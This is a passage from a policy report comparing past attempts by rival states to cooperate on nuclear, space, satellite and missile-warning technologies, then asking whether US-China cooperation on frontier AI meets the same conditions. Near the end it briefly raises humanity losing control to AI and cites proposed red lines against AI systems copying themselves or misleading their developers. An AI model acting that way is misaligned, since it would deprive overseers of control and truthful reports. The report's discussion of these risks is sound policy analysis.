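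A weaker institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency, did succeed. Founded in 1957, it inspects civilian nuclear material but does not own mines or run reactors. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it a larger role and let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. According to one study that Hatz reviewed, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other, because both then gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

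### Satellite navigation

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver measures how long the signals from at least four satellites take to arrive and uses those times to calculate its own position. The same signals can guide a delivery truck or a missile. The United States launched its first GPS satellite in 1978, and the Soviet Union followed with GLONASS in 1982. Both were military systems, and neither government seriously proposed merging them.

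The United States gave civilians the basic GPS signal for free, so other countries had little reason to pay for it, as with the Super Collider's results. Their only reason to pay was to gain control, because the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it to an enemy in wartime.

China had reason to worry about relying on another country's satellite navigation. *BeiDou*, an article from the US National Defense University, recounts that GPS was unexpectedly disrupted during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995-96, and that the Chinese army lost track of missiles it had fired. The article dates China's decision to build its own system, BeiDou, to this incident. According to China's official history, work on the first version had already begun in 1994, so the crisis more likely strengthened an existing plan. Russia agreed in 2000 to let China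 use GLONASS, even for guided weapons, but China kept building BeiDou.

In 2003, the European Union offered China a partnership in Galileo, its planned satellite navigation system, because it wanted money and customers. China agreed to invest about €200 million and paid €5 million for a small ownership stake. But Galileo would also have an encrypted government signal, the Public Regulated Service, which armies and police could use when other signals were jammed. The European governments decided that no outside authority would have access to it. SpaceNews reported that the governments would probably refund the Chinese deposit, minus expenses.

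China would have been helping to pay for a service without access to its most valuable part, the encrypted signal. It already had three navigation satellites in orbit by 2003, and it completed a worldwide system in 2020. Europe gave up China's money, and its companies faced a strong competitor.

The two sides then quarreled over radio frequencies. China planned to broadcast a BeiDou signal on the same frequency as Galileo's encrypted one. An army wants to jam its enemy's navigation signals while still using its own, which is very difficult if both share a frequency. According to The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese*, the overlap would make the European signal nearly useless to armed forces unless China agreed to its use. At a meeting in December 2008, American negotiators settled some minor points with China, but the Europeans could not persuade it to change its plan.

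China's motives are uncertain. In the Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009), a Chinese professor said that Europe would have to offer good enough compensation, and that China would not trade the frequency at all if the frequency had unique military advantages. Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, saw the dispute as retaliation for Europe's treatment of China over Galileo, according to Inside GNSS's *Remembrance of Things Past*. China could have had both motives, since a frequency that embarrassed Europe was also useful in bargaining.

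The United States and Europe had settled an almost identical dispute a few years earlier. American officials feared that Galileo's encrypted signal would overlap a new military GPS signal, so that American forces could not jam one without disrupting the other. In 2004 the Europeans agreed to move their signal. The two sides then designed a common civilian signal, which they adopted in 2007. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* credits these two agreements with a lasting influence on satellite navigation worldwide. The 2004 agreement came up for renewal in 2026, according to the Belfer Center.

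In December 2017 the United States and China also agreed that the civilian signals of GPS and BeiDou were compatible (they do not interfere with each other) and interoperable (one receiver can combine them). An ordinary phone can now use all four global systems at once, so it is more likely to find enough satellites between tall buildings.

Compatibility was much easier to agree on than a joint system. The engineers had to discuss only the open signals, whose design each country publishes so that manufacturers can build receivers, so almost nothing leaked. No country depended on another's satellites, and anyone with an antenna could check that the other side kept its promises. But this worked only for civilian signals. When China and Europe had to discuss a frequency with military value, they failed for years to reach even a technical agreement.

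### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research program, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, with some of its weapons in space. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first and then use the shield to stop the few missiles that survived. Within a week of the announcement, Reagan suggested that a future president could give the defense to the Soviet Union to prove that neither side still needed its missiles.

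Reagan repeated the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985 and gave details in a letter in July 1986. Both sides would limit themselves to research and testing for five years. A country that then wanted to deploy missile defenses would have to offer a plan for sharing their benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two sides could not agree on the plan within two years, either could deploy its defenses after giving six months' notice.

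At their October 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, Gorbachev told Reagan he could not take seriously the offer to share the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the US missile defense program. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, advanced machine tools or even milking machines, so sharing SDI would amount to a second American revolution. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits could not be shared.

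Reagan was probably sincere, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt him. Washington and its allies were still restricting exports of much less sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could build a shield, and he could not bind his successors. Many American officials disliked the idea because an engineer who knows how a defense finds and tracks missiles can design missiles to evade it.

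The timing of the promise was a deeper problem. The United States would have to share its defenses only once they worked, when it would have the most to lose by sharing and the Soviet Union would have the least power to insist. Gorbachev could therefore have refused even if he believed Reagan was sincere. Baruch's promise to give up American bombs at the end of a long process had the same weakness. Kennedy's Moon offer of 1963 had at least proposed that the two countries work together from the start.

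At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. In 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating their shorter- and intermediate-range land-based missiles, after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to SDI. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, so neither had to rely on a promise about the distant future. The United States never built the missile shield Reagan had described.

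### The missile warning center

In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from Norway and briefly feared an American missile attack. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, and Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the operators. Russia's warning network was also deteriorating, partly because some of its radars were now in other countries, so Americans had reason to want Russian officers to have better information.

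In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to exchange data on missile launches. On June 4, 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed an agreement in Moscow to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center there. The agreement, published in the Clinton White House's *The President's Trip to Europe*, called for an "uninterrupted exchange" of information from both countries' warning systems. American and Russian officers would work side by side and could ask each other about anything unusual. They would share processed information, such as the time and direction of a launch, instead of raw readings that might reveal how good each side's sensors were. That December the two governments signed a second document with more detailed rules for notifying each other of launches, according to the Clinton Library.

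Around New Year 2000, Russian officers spent several weeks with American colleagues at an air base in Colorado, watching for false alarms of a missile attack in case computers failed when the date changed. This showed that the two countries could run a warning center together, but the permanent center they planned never opened.

The immediate obstacles were taxes and liability. Around 2001, Fox News reported that the two countries had chosen a building on the edge of Moscow. Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction work. A Pentagon official said the center could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides resolved these issues within two months. They did not, and in June 2008 American lawyers were in Moscow discussing liability again, according to a leaked U.S. State Department cable.

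Liability was a real concern because an accident on a building site could lead to expensive claims, but the two governments had dealt with it before. The 1992 agreement for the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid for dismantling Soviet weapons, exempted American aid from Russian taxes and protected the United States from most claims. Russia badly needed that money in 1992, but ten years later it was much less willing to accept such terms.

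Politics also made the center less attractive. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defenses, and it later planned to put interceptors in Poland. Russia saw these as a threat to its own missiles. In August 2008, two months after the lawyers' meeting, Russia went to war with Georgia. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in July 2009 to work on the center again, but nothing came of it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences paper *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* called the center potentially pathbreaking but "currently non-operational".

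It is hard to say how much of the delay was political. Neither government publicly rejected the project, and leaders kept endorsing it. Most likely, they thought it was worth announcing, but no president considered it urgent enough to overrule his tax officials and lawyers. Russia was also building new radars, so American data became less valuable to it with each year of delay.

An older and simpler arrangement lasted much longer. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, with a direct link between them. The next year they promised to use the link to announce tests of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Each country staffs and pays for its own center on its own soil, so they avoided the problems of imported equipment and shared construction. The American center was still in daily contact with Moscow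 when Hammer wrote *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*. Even when Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches.

### Two networks of communications satellites

A communications satellite relays telephone calls and television between distant places. In the early 1960s the United States had the best satellites and wanted to lead a worldwide system before rivals could set up their own. Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962. Two years later the United States and ten other countries, mostly allies, founded INTELSAT to own the satellites jointly. More than 60 governments and telecommunications companies eventually took part.

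INTELSAT members divided costs, profits and votes according to their expected use of the system. Comsat started with a 61 percent share and managed the network. Each country built its own ground stations, which carried little military risk, while the United States launched the satellites. This let other countries benefit without learning how to build rockets that could also carry warheads. Even so, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected in 1972 to selling ground station equipment to China because it might improve the Chinese army's communications.

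The Soviet Union showed little interest in joining INTELSAT. It handled only a small part of the world's international telephone traffic, so it would have had very few votes in an organization dominated by an American company. It also had an alternative in Molniya 1, a communications satellite it launched in April 1965, less than three weeks after INTELSAT's first satellite. Molniya 1's long, tilted orbit suited the Soviet Union's far northern territory.

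In 1968 the Soviet Union proposed its own organization, Intersputnik, and nine socialist states signed the founding agreement in November 1971. Every member had one vote, an attractive contrast with INTELSAT. This equality was partly nominal, because the members relied on Soviet satellites.

American control also annoyed INTELSAT's other members. In 1971 they negotiated a permanent agreement that limited Comsat's votes and gave every government an equal voice in a new assembly. The United States would launch France and West Germany's Symphonie satellites only if they did not compete commercially with INTELSAT, and this dispute helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane. Even allies may prefer to pay for their own version of an essential technology when the leading country controls it.

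The superpowers did use the two networks together for one important link, the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline originally depended on cables and radio, and accidents could cut it off. In September 1971, two months before the socialist states founded Intersputnik, the superpowers agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through INTELSAT and the other through Soviet Molniya satellites. The circuits entered service in 1978. Each side supplied a complete circuit and ground stations at its own end, so the hotline could keep working if either circuit failed.

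### Why the national programs won

The side that was ahead usually held back what the other side wanted most. Baruch postponed giving up the American bombs, Europe withheld Galileo's encrypted signal, and INTELSAT gave the Soviet Union no prospect of real influence. In all three cases, the other side was already building its own version and had the means to finish it. An offer to share has to be better than building alone, which may be why the high cost of these systems did so little to bring rivals together. The Soviet Union paid for a bomb program while rebuilding from a devastating war, and China paid for an entire navigation system of its own when it could have had a small part of Galileo for €200 million.

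Control mattered at least as much as secrecy in these cases. A government that relies on a rival for bombs, navigation or missile defense may lose them in the crisis it needs them for. This is the most severe form of D, the harm from depending on a partner. A joint project can limit leakage by dividing the work into sealed components, as the Apollo-Soyuz engineers did, but engineering cannot guarantee that a rival will keep a service running during a war.

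The missile warning center, by contrast, carried little risk, because it would have added to each side's own warnings instead of replacing them and required little sensitive information. It still failed over a tax bill because neither side urgently needed it.

In the arrangements that lasted, every country kept control of its own equipment. Governments agreed only on what passed between them, such as a launch notice, a hotline message or the shape of a civilian radio signal. Each government benefited without waiting years and could soon tell if another had stopped complying. These agreements belong to the two lowest levels of cooperation, data exchange and coordinated national programs. They made a few kinds of accident less likely, though they did not slow the competition in missiles or satellites. They also demanded little enough that governments could keep them when relations turned bad.

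## The cases compared

The table below compares 15 attempts by rival states to cooperate on fusion, spaceflight, particle physics, nuclear weapons and satellites. Seven led to a joint venture, two led to looser cooperation and six failed. Three further projects, mainly among allies, are at the bottom because they show the effects of cost more clearly.

Each column follows a rule, applied to the time when the states made or rejected the deal:

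- Strategic value is high if either government thought the technology important to its armed forces or was still racing the other for it.
- Cost pressure is high if a government was likely to drop or shrink its part for lack of money.
- A scientist network is strong if specialists from the two sides had already worked together or had met regularly for several years.
- Leaders' purpose records whether top leaders on both sides, one side or neither wanted an agreement for political reasons.
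- Secrets are separable if each side could do its part without explaining how sensitive equipment worked.
- The capability gap is large if one side had no working version of the technology or was roughly ten years behind.
- The level reached is the highest of the four levels of cooperation, from data exchange to a common institution.
- The last column gives the outcome after relations worsened, or how the project ended if it finished first.

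A question mark means that the evidence is thin or that the entry could reasonably go the other way.

| Attempt | Strategic value | Cost pressure | Scientist network | Leaders' purpose | Secrets separable | Capability gap | Level reached | When rivalry returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, 1985–2006 | Low | High | Strong | Both | Yes | Small | Common institution | Russia stayed after 2022 |
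| Apollo-Soyuz, 1972 | Low? | Low | Weak | Both | Yes | Small | Joint project | Flight completed, no successor |
| Space station with Russia, 1993 | Low | High | Strong? | Both | Yes | Small | Joint project | Survived 2014 and 2022 |
| Serpukhov accelerator, 1967 | Low | Low? | Strong | Both? | Yes? | Small | Joint project | Survived 1968 |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | High | Low | Weak? | Both | Yes? | Small | Joint project | Completed as planned |
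| Russian weapons laboratories, 1992 | High | High | Strong | Both | Yes? | Small | Joint project | Mostly ended in 2014 |
| Chinese weapons laboratory, 1994 | High | Low? | Strong? | Neither | Yes? | Large | Joint project? | Collapsed in 1999 |
| Civilian navigation signals, 2017 | High | Low | Strong? | Neither | Yes | Small | Coordinated programs | Still in use |
| Missile launch notices, 1987–88 | High | Low | Weak? | Both | Yes | Small | Data exchange | Russia kept them in 2023 |
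| Joint Moon landing, 1963 | High | Low? | Weak | One? | No | Small? | None | – |
| Space station with China, 2007–11 | High? | Low | Weak | One | Yes? | Large | None | – |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | High | Low | Weak | One? | No | Large | None | – |
| Shared missile defense, 1983–86 | High | Low? | Weak | One | No | Large? | None | – |
| Missile warning center, 1998–2000 | High | Low? | Strong? | Both | Yes | Small? | None (signed, never opened) | – |
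| Galileo with China, 2003 | High | Low? | Weak? | Both? | Yes | Small | None | – |
| *Mainly allies:* | | | | | | | | |
| INTELSAT, 1964 | High? | High | Weak? | One | Yes | Large | Common institution | Soviet bloc built its own |
| Super Collider, 1987–93 | Low? | High | Strong | One | Yes | Small | None | – |
| Large Hadron Collider, 1996–97 | Low | High | Strong | Neither | Yes | Small | Common institution | CERN cut Russian ties in 2024 |

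### What the joint ventures had in common

Low strategic value comes closest to predicting success. All four attempts by rivals in fields of low value led to joint projects. Only three of the 11 in fields of high value did, and all three involved nuclear weapons. Those projects dealt with measuring explosions and guarding bomb material, so neither side had to help the other build better weapons. Rivals can apparently run a joint project in a vital field if they choose a small enough part of it.

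In all seven joint ventures, the partners could keep their secrets separate from the shared work, although this is doubtful for four of them. All three attempts where this was impossible failed. The warning center and the Galileo partnership also failed, even though their secrets could be kept separate. In Galileo, Europe kept the most valuable part to itself.

Engineers can sometimes separate what a rival needs to verify from what must stay secret. In 2000, American and Russian specialists demonstrated a device at Los Alamos for checking plutonium in a closed container. It displayed only a yes or no on whether the material met an agreed standard, so inspectors never saw the measurements that would have revealed the plutonium's exact composition. Diplomatic troubles kept the two governments from using the device to verify an agreement, but the demonstration showed that the technical problem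 had a workable solution.

Leaders on both sides wanted an agreement in six of the seven joint ventures and in only two of the six failures. The exception among the joint ventures, the Chinese laboratory exchange, was the first to collapse.

The three joint ventures under high cost pressure have lasted about 20 years or more. Cost pressure was low in all six failures, but this is partly a result of the coding rule, because a government usually finds the money for a technology it considers vital, as the Soviet Union did for its bomb.

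Networks of scientists were strong in five of the joint ventures. Apollo-Soyuz shows that rivals can manage without a strong network if they bring the right people together quickly. In 1964, NASA complained that the Soviet academicians it dealt with seemed a step removed from the space program and often poorly informed about its hardware. The docking talks went better once the designers themselves met. Networks can outlast official programs. The Stanford program that Brandt and Hecker describe built on much older ties between American and Chinese scientists.

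### Three close pairs

Scientist networks were weak and cost pressure was low for both the Moon offer and the docking mission, so neither condition explains why only the docking mission went ahead. By 1972, however, the race was over, leaders in both capitals wanted a sign of détente, and engineers had found a way to join the spacecraft without either side explaining how its own worked.

These changes probably reinforced one another. Docking hardware that NASA had considered too sensitive to share in 1964 became easier to share partly because secrecy mattered less. The race had also limited public support for cooperation. Americans in 1962 seemed mildly in favor of it as long as it did not harm the goal of reaching the Moon, according to the official history reproduced by Apollo Explorer.

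The Super Collider and the Large Hadron Collider have almost the same entries in the table. The only clear difference is in leaders' purpose, yet the Super Collider, which had more political backing, was the one that failed. The five conditions therefore miss something important. Foreign governments doubted Congress and lacked control over the Super Collider. Both problems belong to D, the harm from depending on a partner, which none of the five conditions directly covers.

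The two laboratory exchanges are harder to compare because they differed in cost pressure, in their leaders' purpose and in the gap between the two sides' capabilities. The Chinese network was also thin for one with such a long history. An American participant noticed that the Chinese scientists were all either over 60 or under 30, because the Cultural Revolution had wiped out much of the generation between. Funding to run and supervise the exchange covered only about 2.2 full-time staff over three years.

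Both governments also restricted the exchange. According to Hecker, Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada Test Site in 1994, after China had shown Americans its own site, and the Department of Energy refused. A Chinese institute later declined a joint seismic experiment because it feared the data would reveal the size of past Chinese tests.

Even the collapse of the exchange with China had partly unrelated causes. The House committee whose report ended it began by investigating American satellite companies that had used Chinese rockets, and only later turned to the weapons laboratories. The exchange was easy to sacrifice because no president had championed it. The Russian exchanges had much more support from leaders and lasted about four times as long, but they also shrank once that support was gone.

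### How far behind a partner should be

A 2025 study of precedents for AI safety argues that ambitious cooperation is more feasible when one country is well ahead of the other. It examines INTELSAT, the American laboratories' exchanges with Russia and China, and international encryption standards. The study counts a collaboration as successful if it achieved its stated goals without leaking other sensitive information. It relies mostly on English-language sources, makes no strong claims about what would have happened otherwise, and acknowledges that other factors may explain its results.

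The study also finds that cooperation is easier when scientists already know each other, when officials approve the topics in advance and when the work attracts little publicity. Projects to guard against thieves and terrorists did better than projects to reduce the danger of war between the partners. These findings fit the laboratory exchanges well.

The claim about capability gaps rests mainly on INTELSAT. The United States was several years ahead in communications satellites and could largely set the terms. Its lead may also have made it more generous. CIA documents from the early 1970s indicate that American officials thought the Soviet-led network, Intersputnik, was too far behind to compete worldwide, so they wanted to bring the Soviet Union into INTELSAT. By 1979 ground stations for INTELSAT satellites were operating in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania.

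NASA's administrator, Webb, had been less hopeful about large gaps. In *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs*, Webb (1964) expected a country that was far ahead to lose interest in trading lunar data, and two close competitors to keep critical findings secret. But he thought some cooperation was still possible in a close race. His report suggested that the two countries might share supply flights to the Moon after the first landings if they had similar schedules and similarly ambitious plans. It also proposed trading different kinds of contributions, such as American round-the-clock tracking of distant spacecraft for Soviet samples of the lunar surface.

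The rival cases give the 2025 study little support. Four attempts had a large gap, and only the Chinese laboratory exchange made any progress. INTELSAT succeeded with a large gap, but its founders were mostly American allies. The study's own evidence on nuclear laboratories also counts against it, because it reports Hecker's view that exchanges with China were riskier than those with Russia, since China's program was less advanced and had more to gain from each one.

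Tucker's model of rival partners helps reconcile these views. The more a leading state minds losing its lead (α), the weaker the partner it wants. If the benefit of working together (c) is 2, the leading state wants an equal partner once α falls to about 0.74. A large gap between partners should therefore matter most for sensitive technologies, where it eases the leading state's fear of losing its lead, while near-equals can work together on something like fusion.

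But the model covers only the leader's choice. The weaker state also has to agree, and the Soviet Union refused to in 1946. A large gap can make the leader more willing to share while making the weaker state less willing to accept.

Rivals may need cooperation most when the gap between them is small. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can increase overall risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

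The size of the gap between two programs probably matters less than whether each side has something the other wants. For the space station, Russia offered flight experience in exchange for American money, and at Serpukhov one side offered use of the accelerator in exchange for the other's instruments. Each pair could have had a reason to trade whether the two sides were close or far apart overall.

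### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Fifteen attempts are very few for six conditions, which could combine in 64 ways even if each had only two possible values. Chance could easily produce these patterns. For example, 12 of the 15 attempts had separable secrets. If separability had no effect, all seven joint ventures would still fall among those 12 about one time in eight, by a rough calculation, because 792 of the 6,435 ways to choose seven attempts from the 15 use only those 12.

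The pattern for low strategic value is stronger, and chance would produce it only about one time in 39. But it depends on a doubtful entry for the space station's strategic value when the United States excluded China. If that value was low, the pattern is weaker, and chance would produce one at least as strong about one time in ten. Chance would produce a result at least as bad for large capability gaps about one time in three. All these figures assume that the attempts were independent, which they were not, because the same governments and sometimes the same people took part in several.

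Hindsight also affects the coding, because it is easy to call a secret separable after engineers have separated it. It affects the choice of cases too, because historians write more about famous projects than about offers nobody accepted. The six failures correct for this only partly, since each involved a prominent proposal or dispute. An appendix to the 1964 NASA report lists smaller American offers that the Soviet Union had turned down, including help with tracking its crewed flights, tests with communications satellites and shared standards for keeping the Moon and Mars free of contamination. Most would have revealed little, so adding them would show even more clearly that separable secrets do not guarantee a deal.

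Other missing cases would strengthen the pattern for strategic value. In the most sensitive fields, such as making submarines harder to detect, governments probably saw so little chance of a joint program that nobody proposed one.

The Soviet collapse helped bring about two of the seven joint ventures, the space station with Russia and the Russian laboratory exchanges. It reduced American fears, gave leaders an urgent reason to act and, at the same time, left Russia short of money. Without those two cases, ITER is the only joint venture between rivals that faced high cost pressure. The collapse may have hurt cooperation with China. Hecker notes that Washington and Beijing had pursued scientific cooperation in the 1970s partly to balance against the Soviet Union, a motive that disappeared in 1991.

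Allied projects can also make cooperation between rivals look easier than it is. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends INTELSAT as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), largely because AGI would probably have mostly commercial uses. That is a reasonable argument about how to design an institution, but INTELSAT was an allied project, so it is weak evidence that rivals would join one.

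The 2025 study of precedents has the same weakness in its encryption cases. The main success it cites is an American contest held from 1997 to 2000 to choose a new standard for protecting unclassified data. Cryptographers from 12 countries submitted 15 designs, and public review turned up successful attacks on five of them. All the entrants came from the United States or friendly countries, so the contest shows the value of open review but not whether rivals would take part. The study's other encryption case shows that shared standards can be risky even among friendly countries. The US National Security Agency secretly promoted a random-number generator with a hidden weakness, and an international standards body approved it in 2005.

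### Necessary, helpful and untestable conditions

Separable secrets look necessary for a joint venture between rivals. The statistical evidence for this is modest, but the reasoning is strong, because without them a state would have to hand over the knowledge it most wants to protect. Political purpose on both sides is close to necessary. Every joint venture had it except the Chinese laboratory exchange, which may have been too small to count as a joint project. Low strategic value is not necessary to start a joint project, but it may be necessary to sustain one. The three that survived a serious crisis (ITER, the space station and Serpukhov) were all in fields of low strategic value.

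High costs and scientist networks help rivals cooperate, but neither is required, since several joint ventures lacked one or the other. High costs give rivals a reason to start large projects and stay in them, and networks let governments act quickly once they have decided to cooperate.

These cases cannot show whether a large capability gap helps or hurts, because the only clear success with a large gap was among allies. They also cannot separate the effects of political timing and falling strategic value, because the two usually changed together. The two colliders suggest that a partner's reliability may matter as much as any of the five conditions, but testing this would require better evidence of what each government expected the other to do.

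## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Rivals have found it hardest to share technologies they considered vital, and the United States and China now treat frontier AI as vital. It should help that their researchers know each other, their best models are months apart, and their presidents have been meeting often. But American AI companies do not need foreign money, and private firms hold most of the knowledge that a joint project would use.

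### Controls on chips and models

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in data centers in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that using the controlled chips in a data center now requires an American license if the center provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The rule also requires licenses to sell the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

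BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits. It also wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would help "protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

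Diplomacy may have slowed the controls but did not stop them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting advanced American chips made by Nvidia to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that President Donald Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The government issued the new rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping.

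In September, Trump also ordered the government to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The following month he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Putting an intelligence chief in charge is a stronger sign than the new term that the administration sees AI as a security matter.

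China proposed controls of its own on October 16. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies on the draft list. China would ban exports of core technology from models trained on its most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. Other technologies would need permission. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article on the draft, lists three tests for restricting a large model's core technology, any one of which is enough:

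- Training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns.
- The model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

China's commerce ministry said the draft did not target any country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) gives its purpose as safeguarding national security and protecting core technologies while staying open to trade. The draft exempts technology that companies have already released as open source or described in published papers, so it does not cover many of China's best models.

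It is less clear that China is racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it does not yet appear determined to do so. The October draft is compatible with their view, since a government can guard its technology without racing to build something much more powerful. But frontier AI clearly has high strategic value by the standard used for the historical cases, which requires only one government to see it that way.

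### What could reduce AI's strategic value

Governments opened fusion research after progress had stalled, whereas AI models were still improving quickly in 2026. AI's strategic value could still fall if better models turned out to bring little military advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite skeptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably find an enemy's submarines or block all its missiles, because the enemy would take countermeasures. Others think spies would soon erase any lead.

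If the skeptics are right, being a few months ahead is worth much less than governments assume. But governments act on what they expect, and they cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that countries are likely to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. So a plateau would have to be obvious to both governments before it made them more willing to share.

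Wide diffusion could also lower the value of a lead. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Trying to keep these models from a rival is pointless, much as the United States and China had little to lose by making their civilian navigation signals work together. States then compete over newer models and the chips that run them, as they did over encrypted signals in satellite navigation. Diffusion also lets criminals and terrorists use capable models, which may give governments more reason to cooperate against misuse.

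A shared fear of losing control of AI could change rival states' incentives more deeply. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of an AI race: a country could lose it, it could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of its future to AI. Unlike losing the race, losing control to AI would hurt everyone.

A simple example with arbitrary numbers shows how this fear might work. Suppose a state values winning at 10 and would lose 100 if AI escaped human control. If p is the chance of that loss, racing is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, which becomes negative once p passes about 9 percent. A government will therefore race if it thinks the chance is 1 percent, but would prefer that nobody race if it thinks the chance is 20 percent.

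But even two frightened governments might keep developing AI, because a government that stopped alone would still face much of the danger and would also give up the benefits of winning. Each would need good evidence that the other had stopped too.

In the test for joint ventures, S + B > w × R + D, fear of losing control of AI raises the benefit of cooperating (B), while fear of a rival's AI raises the weight on the rival's gain (w). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed the second fear in November when he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both fears can grow as models improve, so alarming progress does not necessarily lead rivals to cooperate.

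### The cost of frontier AI

Training frontier AI is so expensive that researchers have proposed sharing the cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as its GPT-2. He cited a forecast that another increase of that size was possible by 2030, and estimated that the data center for it would need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought almost no company could afford this, and suggested that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together.

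A few companies are spending on the scale that Belfield described, and they have not needed foreign governments to help. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The total, roughly $500 billion, is more than 15 times what the European Union expects to pay for its share of ITER over several decades. Not all of the companies' spending is for frontier AI, because the same data centers run ordinary cloud services and Amazon also builds warehouses.

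AI companies can raise money at home because they already sell their models, and investors will cover large losses in the hope of later profits. Nobody has sold electricity from a fusion reactor, so governments have had to pay for ITER, and each was glad to have the others contribute. A foreign partner in AI would want some of the profits, or the technology behind them, in return for money that the companies can raise without it.

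China would gain more from sharing than the United States. Chinese companies spend less than the largest American ones. Alibaba, one of China's largest, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, and more money alone would not solve that. The saving from a joint project (S) would therefore be large for China and small for the United States. Tucker's side-payment could help in principle, but Washington is deliberately withholding the chips and is unlikely to release them for cash.

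If AI profits disappoint, investors may stop paying, and cost could then give states a reason to share the work. But companies would probably merge first or ask their own governments for help. Belfield's proposed partnership was for allies and left agreements with adversaries until the last phase, so high costs might produce something more like INTELSAT, the Western satellite network, than ITER.

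### The scientists' network

American and Chinese AI researchers know each other much better than the two countries' space engineers do. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the number of AI papers with authors in both countries roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021, though it grew by only 2.1 percent in the final year. *Wired* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. Although that is only about 3 percent of the papers, it still represents many working relationships.

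Some of these researchers have also met to discuss catastrophic risks at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began near Oxford in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, or misleading its developers about whether it could do such things. These meetings resemble the early Pugwash conferences, where scientists worked out shared ideas before their governments were ready to negotiate.

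The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, involves more countries. About 100 experts worked on the first edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers. The report reviews evidence but does not recommend policies, so governments can take part without committing themselves to anything. Even so, the United States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026.

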